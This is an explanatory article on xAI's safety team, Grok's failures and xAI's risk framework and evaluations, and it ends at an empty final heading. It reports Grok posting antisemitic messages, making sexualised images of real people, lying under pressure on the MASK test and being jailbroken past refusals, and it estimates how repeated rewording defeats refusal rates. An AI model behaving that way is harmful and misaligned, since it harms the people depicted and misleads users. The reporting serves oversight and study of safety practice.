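# xAI's safety team: its size, its work and its power over Grok

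## xAI, Grok and the kinds of work called safety

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that answers questions, writes code, searches the web, and makes and edits images. Grok has its own app and website, and it also replies to posts on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Companies that build such systems usually employ some people to keep them from doing harm. Outsiders have had trouble establishing how many such people xAI had, what they did, and whether anyone had to listen to them. The evidence is thin, and the word "safety" covers several jobs that have little to do with one another.

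### The company and its names

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, several of them from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and released Grok that November. That month, *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) listed the company's leading people for Fortune magazine. Of those listed, only Dan Hendrycks had an evident link to safety. He ran a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, and Musk had recruited him as an adviser. The chart is a poor guide to who did what, because Beltran took several job descriptions from LinkedIn profiles and a list of prominent people would miss a junior engineer who tested models.

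xAI had around thirty staff in April 2024, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight for Devin Kim, an engineer who joined that month and later sued. By the same account, the company grew to thousands of workers, but thousands of them were collecting training data. Many were AI tutors, who label or write example answers from which Grok learns. The share of xAI's people who worked on safety therefore depends heavily on whether the tutors are counted.

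In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. From then on, one company trained the model, ran the Grok account and owned the platform where it posted. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the whole business in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. By the end of March all eleven founding researchers had left. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 in the largest initial public offering to date.

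Musk announced in May 2026 that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, though business customers were still contracting with "X.AI LLC" under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May. xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* that President Trump told federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that Musk agreed on 4 October, in a reply to a user on X, to rename the company SpaceXSI to match.

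He gave no date, but the change did happen. The contracting company in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, is SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. A day later, Kovar (2026) described a sales programme under the same name in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*. SpaceXSI is the current name, although journalists often write "SpaceX". The older name, xAI, is still the most convenient for the business as a whole, since most of the testimony about its safety staff concerns the years when it used that name.

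### Four jobs under one word

Some safety staff work on catastrophic misuse, meaning the use of a model to cause mass harm, for instance with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Their main tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can or will do. They ask the model dangerous questions, then grade how much real help it gives and how often it refuses. When SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, it claimed record scores on two such tests, LatchBio and HackerBench. These measure how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and hacking, according to Deutscher (2026) in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Some researchers in this field also study whether a model might seek power or escape control on its own. Kim's lawyers listed "rogue, power-seeking systems" as a risk alongside bioterrorism and cyber warfare.

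Evaluations measure what a model does, and developers use post-training to change it. The first stage of training produces a base model that can continue almost any text, polite or vile. In post-training, the later stage, staff supply example answers or grade the model's own attempts, and adjust the model so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. Refusals come largely from this stage, as do tone and much of any political slant. That overlap matters at xAI, where Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot and Kim, in mid-2025, was studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. Both men were concerned with how the model should behave, though only Kim would have called this safety.

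Product safety is the engineering done around the finished model. Engineers build filters that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. They can also restrict a feature or switch it off. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, is in practice part of the same layer, whoever writes it. Retraining a model takes days or longer, whereas an engineer can change a system prompt in minutes. That speed helps in an emergency, but it also means a bad edit can reach millions of people before anyone has tested it.

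Trust and safety is the oldest of these jobs, and social networks had staff for it long before chatbots. These staff write the rules on what people may post, deal with reports of abuse, remove posts, suspend accounts and answer police requests.

A user might upload a photograph of a woman he knows and ask Grok to show her in her underwear. A misuse tester will probably never come across this request, because it harms one person rather than thousands. A model that refuses every question about anthrax could still make the picture.

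The post-training staff should have considered this type of request months earlier, along with many others. They had to decide which edits of real people the model should make, such as adding a new background, and which it should decline, and then supply examples of both. The product safety engineers' filters handle the request in the seconds after the user sends it. One filter can check the wording, another can estimate whether the person in the photograph is a child, and a third can inspect the finished image.

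If the picture gets through and the user posts it on X, trust and safety handles it. After someone reports it, a reviewer checks it against the rules, takes it down and perhaps suspends the account. If it is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), US law also requires the company to report it to a national clearing house.

Under the October 2026 terms, anyone who uses Grok's own app or website warrants that they have all the consents needed for a person's likeness. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented, so the clause shifts responsibility to the user without blocking any requests. SpaceXSI also reserves the right to have staff review what users submit when it investigates possible misuse. Neither provision applies to Grok on X, where users agree to X's terms instead.

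A company doesn't need separate people for each of these jobs, and young companies often don't have them. But because the jobs differ, a count of xAI's safety staff means little unless the person giving it says which jobs it includes. One person counting misuse testers and another counting content moderators could give very different numbers and both be right.

### Grok's public failures

Four episodes account for most of Grok's bad reputation:

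- February 2025: an employee added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.
- May 2025: after another unapproved edit, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- July 2025: Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler".
- December 2025 and January 2026: users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children.

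On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that fed into the Grok account on X, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. For the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes and attacked Hollywood's "Jewish executives". It called itself MechaHitler, the name of a robot villain in a 1992 video game.

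xAI deleted some of the posts, took the chatbot offline for a while and rewrote its system prompt, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Turkey banned Grok in the same week, for insulting the country's president. None of this delayed the next model: Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts.

xAI's team apologized late on Friday 11 July and blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. Engadget, in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, quoted the team as saying that this code had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. According to The Decoder, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped back into the system prompt and led Grok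 to match the tone and context of the posts around it. Other lines encouraged it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and not to follow mainstream opinion or the media blindly. A chatbot with those instructions will answer like a Nazi in a thread full of Nazis. On this account, the underlying language model was not to blame.

The timing partly supports xAI's explanation, since a deep flaw in the model would probably have appeared earlier rather than overnight. But Musk undercut that explanation a day later, when he wrote on X that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, which xAI had ruled out as the cause in its apology.

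The Decoder called the official explanation a flimsy excuse and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. It cited Grok 4's visible reasoning, which showed the model searching for Musk's posts before answering questions on immigration, abortion and the Middle East. It also noted that the revised system prompt still invited politically incorrect claims, though now only if empirical evidence supported them.

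In a third version, Kim alleges through Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight that xAI wrote the instructions on purpose, to overcome a supposed bias in the Grok 4 models. He says he had warned Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, that Grok favoured some racial groups over others, and that Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4. He says the company used clumsy instructions when it should have fixed the bias in training.

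xAI's and Kim's accounts are partly compatible. Both blame instructions, and an old instruction could have been written for a political purpose and still have been restored by accident. They disagree about whether anyone at xAI meant those lines to be live on the night of 7 July. The company's internal record of the change would probably settle that, and Kim's lawsuit might lead to its disclosure.

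Whichever version is right, a few dozen trial conversations with the altered prompt, in the sort of threads where Grok replies, would quite possibly have revealed the problem. A test for help with bioweapons would not have caught it.

### What each kind of source can show

Kim's complaint, which his lawyers filed in a California court on 9 June 2026, shows how mixed the evidence is. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 in retaliation for raising safety concerns, and he wants damages. His lawyers wrote the complaint to win, and no court has tested it. Still, it contains names, dates and particular conversations, which xAI can deny on the record, and people are usually more careful when the other side can do that. The complaint deserves the most weight on what Kim himself did and heard, less on what Ba was thinking, and the least on anything that happened after Kim lost his job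 and his access to the company's systems.

Anonymous sources can reveal things that no current employee would say on the record, but readers cannot judge a source's position or grudges, or tell whether two articles rely on the same person. Agreement between outlets helps only if their sources are different people. The date of a report also matters. A description of a team in January is not evidence about the same team in June, especially at xAI, which lost several of its founding researchers in early 2026.

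In a job advertisement, the company states on a known date that it wants someone for certain duties. This is decent evidence of what managers thought was missing, but it does not show that anybody took the job. Several advertisements in a row look much the same from outside whether a team is growing or people keep quitting.

xAI has also published a Risk Management Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for, the limits it has set and who is responsible. A framework of this kind is the best evidence there is of what a company has promised, and it gives outsiders something to hold the company to. On whether staff ran the tests, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release, it is weak evidence. The model card, a developer's published account of a particular model with its safety test results, gets closer to practice, but there the company picks the tests and also marks them.

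## How many people worked on safety, and whether a team remained in 2026

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the company announced on its website that Dan Hendrycks would advise it (Fortune, 2023). An outside adviser can recommend tests and read the results but is unlikely to run them full-time. No public source shows how many hours Hendrycks spent advising xAI.

Hendrycks was still the person to ask about safety in early 2024, when Devin Kim was thinking of joining xAI. Kim asked to speak to Hendrycks and a co-founder, Guodong Zhang, about the company's approach to risk before he took the job, according to his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. Kim's first big project was Starfleet Academy, a platform that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. xAI had about thirty people at the time, so its lack of a safety specialist isn't very damning. One full-time hire would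 have been more than 3 percent of the company, and xAI was still trying to catch up with its competitors.

The company then grew very fast, and safety staffing doesn't seem to have kept pace. In December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, Kim complained to Hendrycks and to Jimmy Ba, the co-founder he reported to, that safety had too few resources and too little support. A month later he told them he was worried that Grok might give people usable instructions for bombs or bioweapons. His lawyers mention no safety team in either episode and first mention one in July 2025. This is weak evidence, because lawyers suing over one man's dismissal have no reason to list his colleagues. Still, if Kim had known of someone in charge of preventing catastrophic misuse, he would presumably have taken his worry about bioweapons to that person.

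### Two or three people

Most later accounts repeat a figure from the Washington Post. In February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, citing two people. The reporters had interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and neither Musk nor xAI answered a detailed request for comment. They described the team's job as preventing major harms, such as a user building cyberweapons with Grok, so the figure covers people working on catastrophic misuse.

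The number can be checked against names. Kim's lawyers identify Alex Pan as a member of the AI safety team in August 2025, and they say Kim moved to it full-time in July, after the MechaHitler posts. Gold's January 2026 CNN article, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, identified the team's leader as Norman Mu, head of the "post-training and reasoning safety team", and named two colleagues who ran related work.

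| Person | Role | Dates on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Outside adviser | From July 2023; still working with Kim in September 2025 | Fortune; Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
| Norman Mu | Led the AI safety team | Announced his exit in early December 2025 | Gold; Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Alex Pan | AI safety team | On the team in August 2025 | Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
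| Devin Kim | AI safety team | July to 15 September 2025 | Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
| Vincent Stark | Head of product safety | Announced his exit in early December 2025 | Gold; Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Alex Chen | Led work on personality and model behaviour | Announced his exit in early December 2025 | Gold; Siddiqui and colleagues |

Mu and Pan were two members of the team, and Kim was a third for about two months of the summer. If Mu and Pan were both there from January until early December, which nobody has confirmed, the team averaged a little over two people for those eleven months. That average closely matches the Post's figure.

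The two articles match less closely than they seem to, though. Mu's title, as Gold gives it, might describe a different team from Pan's. Readers comparing the articles might doubt this reading, but the Post's reporters also mention a small group of senior leaders in charge of "product safety, AI safety and model behaviour", three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving.

 Those three roles match Stark, Mu and Chen, so Mu's team was almost certainly the one the Post counted.

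The Post's wording also doesn't make clear whether the "two or three" included Mu, who was a leader. If not, the team had up to four members, at least one of whom has never been publicly named. Kim spent only part of his time on catastrophic misuse. Besides collecting data on risks such as bioweapons, he continued the study of Grok's political and racial bias that he had begun with Hendrycks in June. Either way, very few people tested Grok for help with weapons.

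### Whom the figure leaves out

The count excludes Stark, Chen and anyone who worked for them. Adding Stark and Chen to Mu, Pan and Kim gives five named people at the peak, in August 2025. No source gives the size of Stark's or Chen's group, so five is a minimum for safety work in the broad sense.

X's safety teams were probably much larger than xAI's, and after March 2025 both belonged to the same company. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. But staff at X found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact, and Gold's sources said that X's safety team had little to no oversight of what Grok posted. Counting X's teams as Grok's safety staff would therefore overstate how many people could act on its problems. Gold also cites a November 2025 report by The Information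 that X had laid off half of an engineering team whose work included trust and safety.

xAI also had hundreds of AI tutors, according to the Post. Whether they count as safety staff depends on what they were instructed to do.

xAI at first told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that rule had changed, and one worker heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. The same number of tutors could make Grok more or less cautious, depending on their instructions.

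### The team's share of the workforce

No public source gives an exact headcount for xAI in 2025. Kim's lawyers said "thousands of workers" used Starfleet, but did not date the figure or say how many were contractors. Their figure is hard to reconcile with the Post's count of hundreds of tutors. The lawyers may have counted everyone who ever used the platform, while the reporters counted only those working at one time.

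Any percentage therefore rests on assumptions. "Thousands" should mean at least 2,000 workers. Two or three people would be 0.1 to 0.15 percent of 2,000 workers, or 0.04 to 0.06 percent of 5,000.

These percentages make xAI look worse than a fair comparison would, because most of the people in the denominator were labelling data. A better denominator would be the number of researchers and engineers who built Grok, but nobody has published it. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since SpaceX bought the company. The full technical staff was larger than that, so three safety staff would have been less than 6 percent of it. If the technical staff numbered 500, which is a guess, two or three safety staff would have been 0.4 to 0.6 percent.

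The number of people working on safety probably matters more than any of these shares. Testing a model for dangerous biology takes about the same work whether the company has 500 employees or 5,000. Two or three people have to test every new model for biology, chemistry and hacking risks, write up the results and help train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If one of them falls ill or resigns, some of that work stops.

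### The exits of December 2025

Mu, Stark and Chen, xAI's heads of AI safety, product safety and model behaviour, announced on X in early December 2025 that they were leaving. The wave of "undressing" images, xAI's worst failure in those areas, began a few weeks later, in late December. Gold reported the three exits in January 2026, though some later accounts put them in February, in the same week as those of two co-founders.

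Mu wrote in his farewell post that, under him, the safety team had produced xAI's first official Risk Management Framework and its first model cards, and had completed several rounds of safety training. That is respectable output for so few people. He made no accusations against the company in that passage, but departing employees seldom do so publicly, whatever they think.

It is unclear why the three left. One source told Gold that, around the time they left, Musk met staff from several teams and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. The source did not say that the meeting caused them to leave.

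Kim alleges that most of the safety team left after xAI dismissed him in September 2025. His lawyers give no names, dates or reasons, and Kim had lost his access to the company by then. If the team had three members including Kim, only two remained, so "most" would have to mean both. Perhaps Pan left as well as Mu, or perhaps Kim was using "safety team" loosely to include Stark and Chen. No public source shows whether Pan stayed.

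### "A dead org"

On 13 February 2026, The Verge published *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), which quoted a former employee who had left earlier that year: "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let the safety team go and that little or no safety review remained, apart from basic filters for things like CSAM. A second former employee, who had left before that month's reorganisation, told Field there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot. He thought Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

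Other outlets soon repeated the quotations. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, for example, relies on The Verge throughout. So the quotations still come from only two witnesses.

They don't quite agree with each other. The first man allowed for basic filters and the second for nothing at all. I take the first to be

 the more careful witness, since he said what was left as well as what had gone. "Let go" is a puzzle too. It normally means that a company dismissed someone, whereas Mu, Stark and Chen announced their own exits. A resignation under pressure can look like either, and so can a dismissal with a polite farewell post.

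The first man also partly blamed the loss of the team for Grok's turn towards sexual content, but the loss can't have started that turn, which began while xAI still had its safety team. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI was asking staff to accept work with sexual material in the spring of 2025, and it released Ani, a flirtatious anime companion, a few weeks after Musk returned to the office. One person who worked on the image generator saw frequent requests to "undress" people from that spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. Losing the team may still have made the December images worse.

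Field also cited a new organisation chart shared by Musk, which readers could check. It had four areas: the main Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and Macrohard, a project meant to emulate whole companies in software. The chart had no safety team, which shows that nobody responsible for safety had a place at the top level. It is weak evidence that xAI had nobody in that role, since a chart of that kind would not have shown a team of two inside the main Grok group.

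Some evidence suggested that a team still existed. On 1 January, when a user complained on X about the bikini images, an xAI employee answered that "the team" was looking into tighter guardrails. In the same month as The Verge's article, the Post reported that xAI was trying to recruit more people to its AI safety team. The two reports don't contradict each other, because a company can advertise jobs on a team that has nobody left in it. Most likely, by February 2026 the team of 2025 had gone or nearly gone, some filters still ran, and other engineers dealt with guardrails when a problem became public.

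### Musk's reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted some of The Verge's quotations on X without comment. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, and that it was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, and that Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket, the one NASA trusts most to carry astronauts. Mowshowitz quotes the full reply and discusses it at length in his newsletter post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon*.

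Musk did not deny that the team had gone. His argument was that its absence was harmless, or even an improvement.

There is a reasonable case for that view. The people who train a model know it best and can fix a fault early, whereas a separate team tends to find it shortly before release, when everyone wants to ship. Once a company has a safety department, other engineers may also stop thinking about safety because they see it as someone else's job. Musk's companies apply the same reasoning elsewhere. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for its share sale, describes a five-step method called "The Algorithm", which includes deleting unnecessary processes before improving the ones that remain.

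xAI's own history gives this argument some support. The company had a safety team in July 2025, and Grok still called itself MechaHitler. Kim's description of the team even resembles Musk's "fake department". He says that Ba dismissed the warnings that he, Hendrycks and others gave, and told them that "AI safety is useless". A team in that position has little power. Kim's remedy would be to give it some, while Musk preferred to do without one.

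The comparison with rockets and cars is much weaker. Musk's statement is false for SpaceX, which has dedicated safety staff. thezvi points to its flight safety and mission assurance teams. The newsletter's counterexample for Tesla, an Environmental, Health & Safety team, is less convincing because such departments usually deal with injuries and pollution at factories, while Musk was talking about how well the car protects its passengers.

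Even if both statements had been true, rockets and cars get much more outside scrutiny than chatbots have had. NASA examined the Dragon capsule for years before it let astronauts fly in it, and government agencies crash-test cars and publish the results. If a company skimps on internal checks, these agencies will probably find the problems. Chatbot safety depends more on what the developer does itself.

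Musk seems to have moved somewhat towards this view. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Each company would need someone to prepare the evidence and answer the reviewers' questions.

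### Who runs the tests if nobody is assigned to them

Even if safety is everyone's job, somebody has to test a new version of Grok when it is nearly ready. That person has to obtain biology questions that experts consider revealing, compare the model's score with the company's limit, and tell the managers if it is over. If engineers change the model the following week, somebody has to do most of this again. Engineers don't complete any of these steps just by making Grok faster or better at coding.

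Engineers with deadlines usually do the work that managers measure. According to two of the Post's sources, Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. An engineer could show progress by raising that number, while a week spent on pathogen questions produced, at best, a reason to delay the release.

Kim's lawyers say that on 12 September 2025, Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. A rubric is a set of criteria for grading a model's answers. The account is third-hand, and it comes from a plaintiff who blames Ba for his dismissal. If it is true, the co-founder in charge of the work didn't know how the company graded it, and Musk himself thought that was a problem. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone at xAI was looking after safety.

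thezvi makes the general point that a company needs both. Security and recruiting are everyone's job in some sense, and companies still employ people who do nothing else. Distributed responsibility has another weakness at a company with xAI's turnover. If knowledge of how to test Grok is spread among the engineers, some of it goes each time one of them leaves, and more than 50 left after the SpaceX purchase.

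Someone has run safety tests since then, because SpaceX claimed record biology and hacking scores for Grok 4.7 in September 2026. It is not public whether a permanent team, engineers borrowed from other work, or an outside firm ran those tests.

### Who leads safety now

Until February 2026, Jimmy Ba was, at least formally, the senior person responsible for safety at xAI. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) described him as the co-founder who led research and safety efforts. If Kim's account of Ba's opinions is accurate, he thought safety was useless. Ba announced his departure on 10 February, about two months after Mu's.

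No public source names a successor to either man. The February chart may not have lasted long, because the organisation kept changing. By mid-March Musk was saying that he was rebuilding xAI from the ground up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). It is also unclear whether Hendrycks still advises the company.

xAI advertised at least one management job dedicated to safety, *Manager, Safety Operations*, in Bastrop, Texas, and later closed the listing. Nothing public shows whether anyone took the job, and a manager in that role would not necessarily have a say in how xAI trains or tests Grok.

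Kim testified at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks was running when he became xAI's adviser. Besides his lawsuit, Kim therefore has a professional interest in the subject, and he is close to the main witness who could support his story. The only SpaceX representative whom Kang names is Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government relations. Asked about Kim's dismissal, she said she did not know about it.

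## Testing Grok for catastrophic misuse and training it to refuse

Two of the three achievements that Norman Mu listed in his farewell post have a clear date. The Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) and the first model card, for Grok 4, are both dated 20 August 2025. The third, safety training, has no public start date. xAI mentions it only in passing in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and admits there that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crimes, so any safety training before Grok 4 hadn't worked well.

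All this work is one process in which staff decide which harms to worry about, test whether the model could contribute to them, train it to refuse, add filters and publish the results.

### Choosing the risks

xAI's August framework covered the risks of malicious use and of losing control over the model. For malicious use, xAI concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

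xAI was most careful with biology and chemistry. It identified five critical steps in an attack: planning it, getting around supply controls, obtaining the materials, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory methods. It worked these out with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and several other expert bodies. If Grok withholds real help only with these steps, it can still answer a student's questions about vaccines.

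xAI did not test Grok 4 for nuclear or radiological help at all. It argued that governments keep the relevant information secret and guard the materials. For hacking it relied on general refusals, because outside testers had found Grok weaker than a human professional at long attacks. That was a reasonable position in August 2025, but it didn't last. In a later framework, dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) acknowledged that frontier models could already give meaningful help with writing exploits and planning attacks.

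The August framework also had a wide exception that let Grok answer a dangerous request if the information was easy to find, for instance by an internet search. Yet xAI warned that AI might help attackers by quickly compiling scattered knowledge, and each piece might be easy to find on its own.

### Running the evaluations

Capability tests measure what the model knows, so staff run them with the safeguards off. xAI's main ones were existing public benchmarks:

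- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has practical laboratory problems written by dozens of virologists.
- BioLP-bench gives the model a laboratory protocol with one fatal mistake, which it has to find.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking.
- Cybench sets 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

In the draft framework of 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) gave each test only a placeholder limit, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for virology. It promised an updated version within three months but took six. If xAI had applied the example limits below to Grok 4 without safeguards, the model would have failed all of them. Grok 4.6 would also have failed the limits for the three tests on which SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a score.

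| Test | Example limit in the draft | Human experts | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% | 60% | 67.4% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% | 47% | Not reported |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | Not given | 87% | 90.0% |
| WMDP, cyber | 50% | Not given | 79% | 90.1% |
| Cybench | 30% | Not given | 43% | Not reported |

The comparison is a little unfair to xAI. The draft's limits were examples, and they seem to apply to a model with its safeguards on, whereas the scores come from models with the safeguards off. Grok 4 also took only the text questions in the virology test. But the best models had already reached 35.4 percent on that test by January 2025, so a limit of 15 percent would have made sense only if xAI expected its safeguards to suppress most of Grok's knowledge.

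### The limits xAI adopted

The August framework drops the limits on knowledge and has two limits on behaviour. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure.

Limiting a model's answers rather than its knowledge is defensible, because vaccine researchers and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and a model without it would be useless to both. But safety then depends on the refusals, so the exact refusal rate matters a good deal.

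A model passes the benchmark if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI hasn't published the number of questions, but if there were 400, a model could answer 19 and still pass, even if all 19 concerned the same step, such as obtaining a pathogen.

Users can also reword a question and try again. If each version had an independent 4.75 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 1 − 0.9525²⁰, or about 62 percent, chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, so the true chance is probably lower for ordinary users. It could be much higher for someone with a good jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. The published limit doesn't specify whether the test includes jailbreaks.

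MASK tests a model's honesty with 1,000 questions. Staff first put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, then ask it separately what it believes, and count the cases where the two answers conflict. To meet xAI's limit, a model must lie fewer than 500 times. Grok 4 scored 0.43, or about 430 lies, with a system prompt telling it to be honest, which xAI found sharply reduced deception. Grok 4 may well have exceeded the limit without this instruction, but the model card gives no figure for that case.

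### Four versions of the framework

xAI rewrote the document twice after August. The December 2025 version, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps both limits and takes its definition of catastrophe from the law. The June 2026 version follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation.

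| Version | Threshold for mass harm | Numerical limits on Grok | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Examples only | A planned "risk owner" each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control |
| August 2025 | The same | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK | Unnamed risk owners |
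| December 2025 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same two | Unnamed risk owners, who also carry out audits |
| June 2026 | No figure | None | Unnamed risk owners |

No version names the risk owners, so an outsider can't tell whether those of August 2025 were still at xAI in January. This matters more than it would at a company with stable staff.

xAI also changed its wording about release. In the draft, it considered safeguards adequate "only if" Grok's scores stayed within the limits, although it allowed that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh a bad result. By August, xAI said only that it would "balance various factors" and that the safeguards it used "may depend" on the scores. Under the firmer June 2026 version, xAI must evaluate a model before release and will release it only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the document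 no longer includes a public number or a named benchmark that anyone else could use to check that judgment.

### Training the refusals and adding filters

xAI has described several methods, and they work at different points.

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to show it examples. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), staff trained Grok 4.1 on good responses to both harmful and harmless questions. The harmless questions are necessary because a model trained only on refusals will start refusing those too.

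A second method is to penalise bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a score determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes using another language model to judge how bad the behaviour in an attempt was, then lowering the score accordingly. xAI sometimes builds special situations that tempt the model to misbehave, and sometimes applies the penalty across ordinary training tasks. This method can discourage behaviour that nobody thought to write an example for, but it doesn't penalise anything the judge misses.

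Putting safeguards in the system prompt takes the least effort. For Grok 4, xAI added its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks to the prompt, and found that the model reasoned through the policy before answering. xAI used the same approach for a coding model a few days later (*Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, 2025).

Filters are separate models that scan the conversation for the critical steps in biology and chemistry. When a filter finds a match, the user gets a short message declining to answer. xAI trained the Grok 4.1 filters on both real user traffic and artificial examples, and used Grok to generate attacks on them.

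### Which models had a card

According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay by the AI safety watchdog AI Lab Watch, the Grok 4 model card was xAI's first, which would mean Grok 3 and earlier Grok models had none.

xAI published Grok 4's model card late, 42 days after Musk presented the model on 9 July 2025. Nolan (2025) had noted its absence eight days after the presentation, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. According to an update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong, xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse to Grok 4's system prompt only in late August. The good results in the card therefore probably describe a safer product than the one people had used for the first six weeks.

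xAI wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent, and another model graded Grok's replies. Grok 4 answered fewer than 5 in 1,000 of them (reported as 0.00 after rounding), and no more than about 1 in 100 when jailbreaks were added. It did worse on AgentHarm, a test in which the model can use tools to carry out malicious tasks. There it answered 14 percent of requests.

In the card, xAI said it had translated the requests into five languages besides English. Three months later, in the Grok 4.1 card, it acknowledged that the earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only English. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the correction, but a model that refuses a request in English may well answer it in Arabic, and for three months xAI had publicly claimed to have tested for this.

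A more basic problem is that the 0.00 figure comes from the broad set of criminal requests, whereas the framework's limit applies to the biology and chemistry benchmark. The Grok 4 card has no result for that benchmark. The LessWrong essay pointed out at the time that xAI had published a pass mark for catastrophic misuse and then didn't say whether Grok 4 had passed.

xAI soon published more cards, for Grok Code Fast 1 on 26 August, Grok 4 Fast on 19 September and Grok 4.1 on 17 November. Drew says in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI broke the new framework with Grok Code Fast 1. xAI kept publishing cards after Mu left, with one for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 and later ones for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. So someone was running safety tests by the spring, well before the Grok 4.7 results.

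### The latest results

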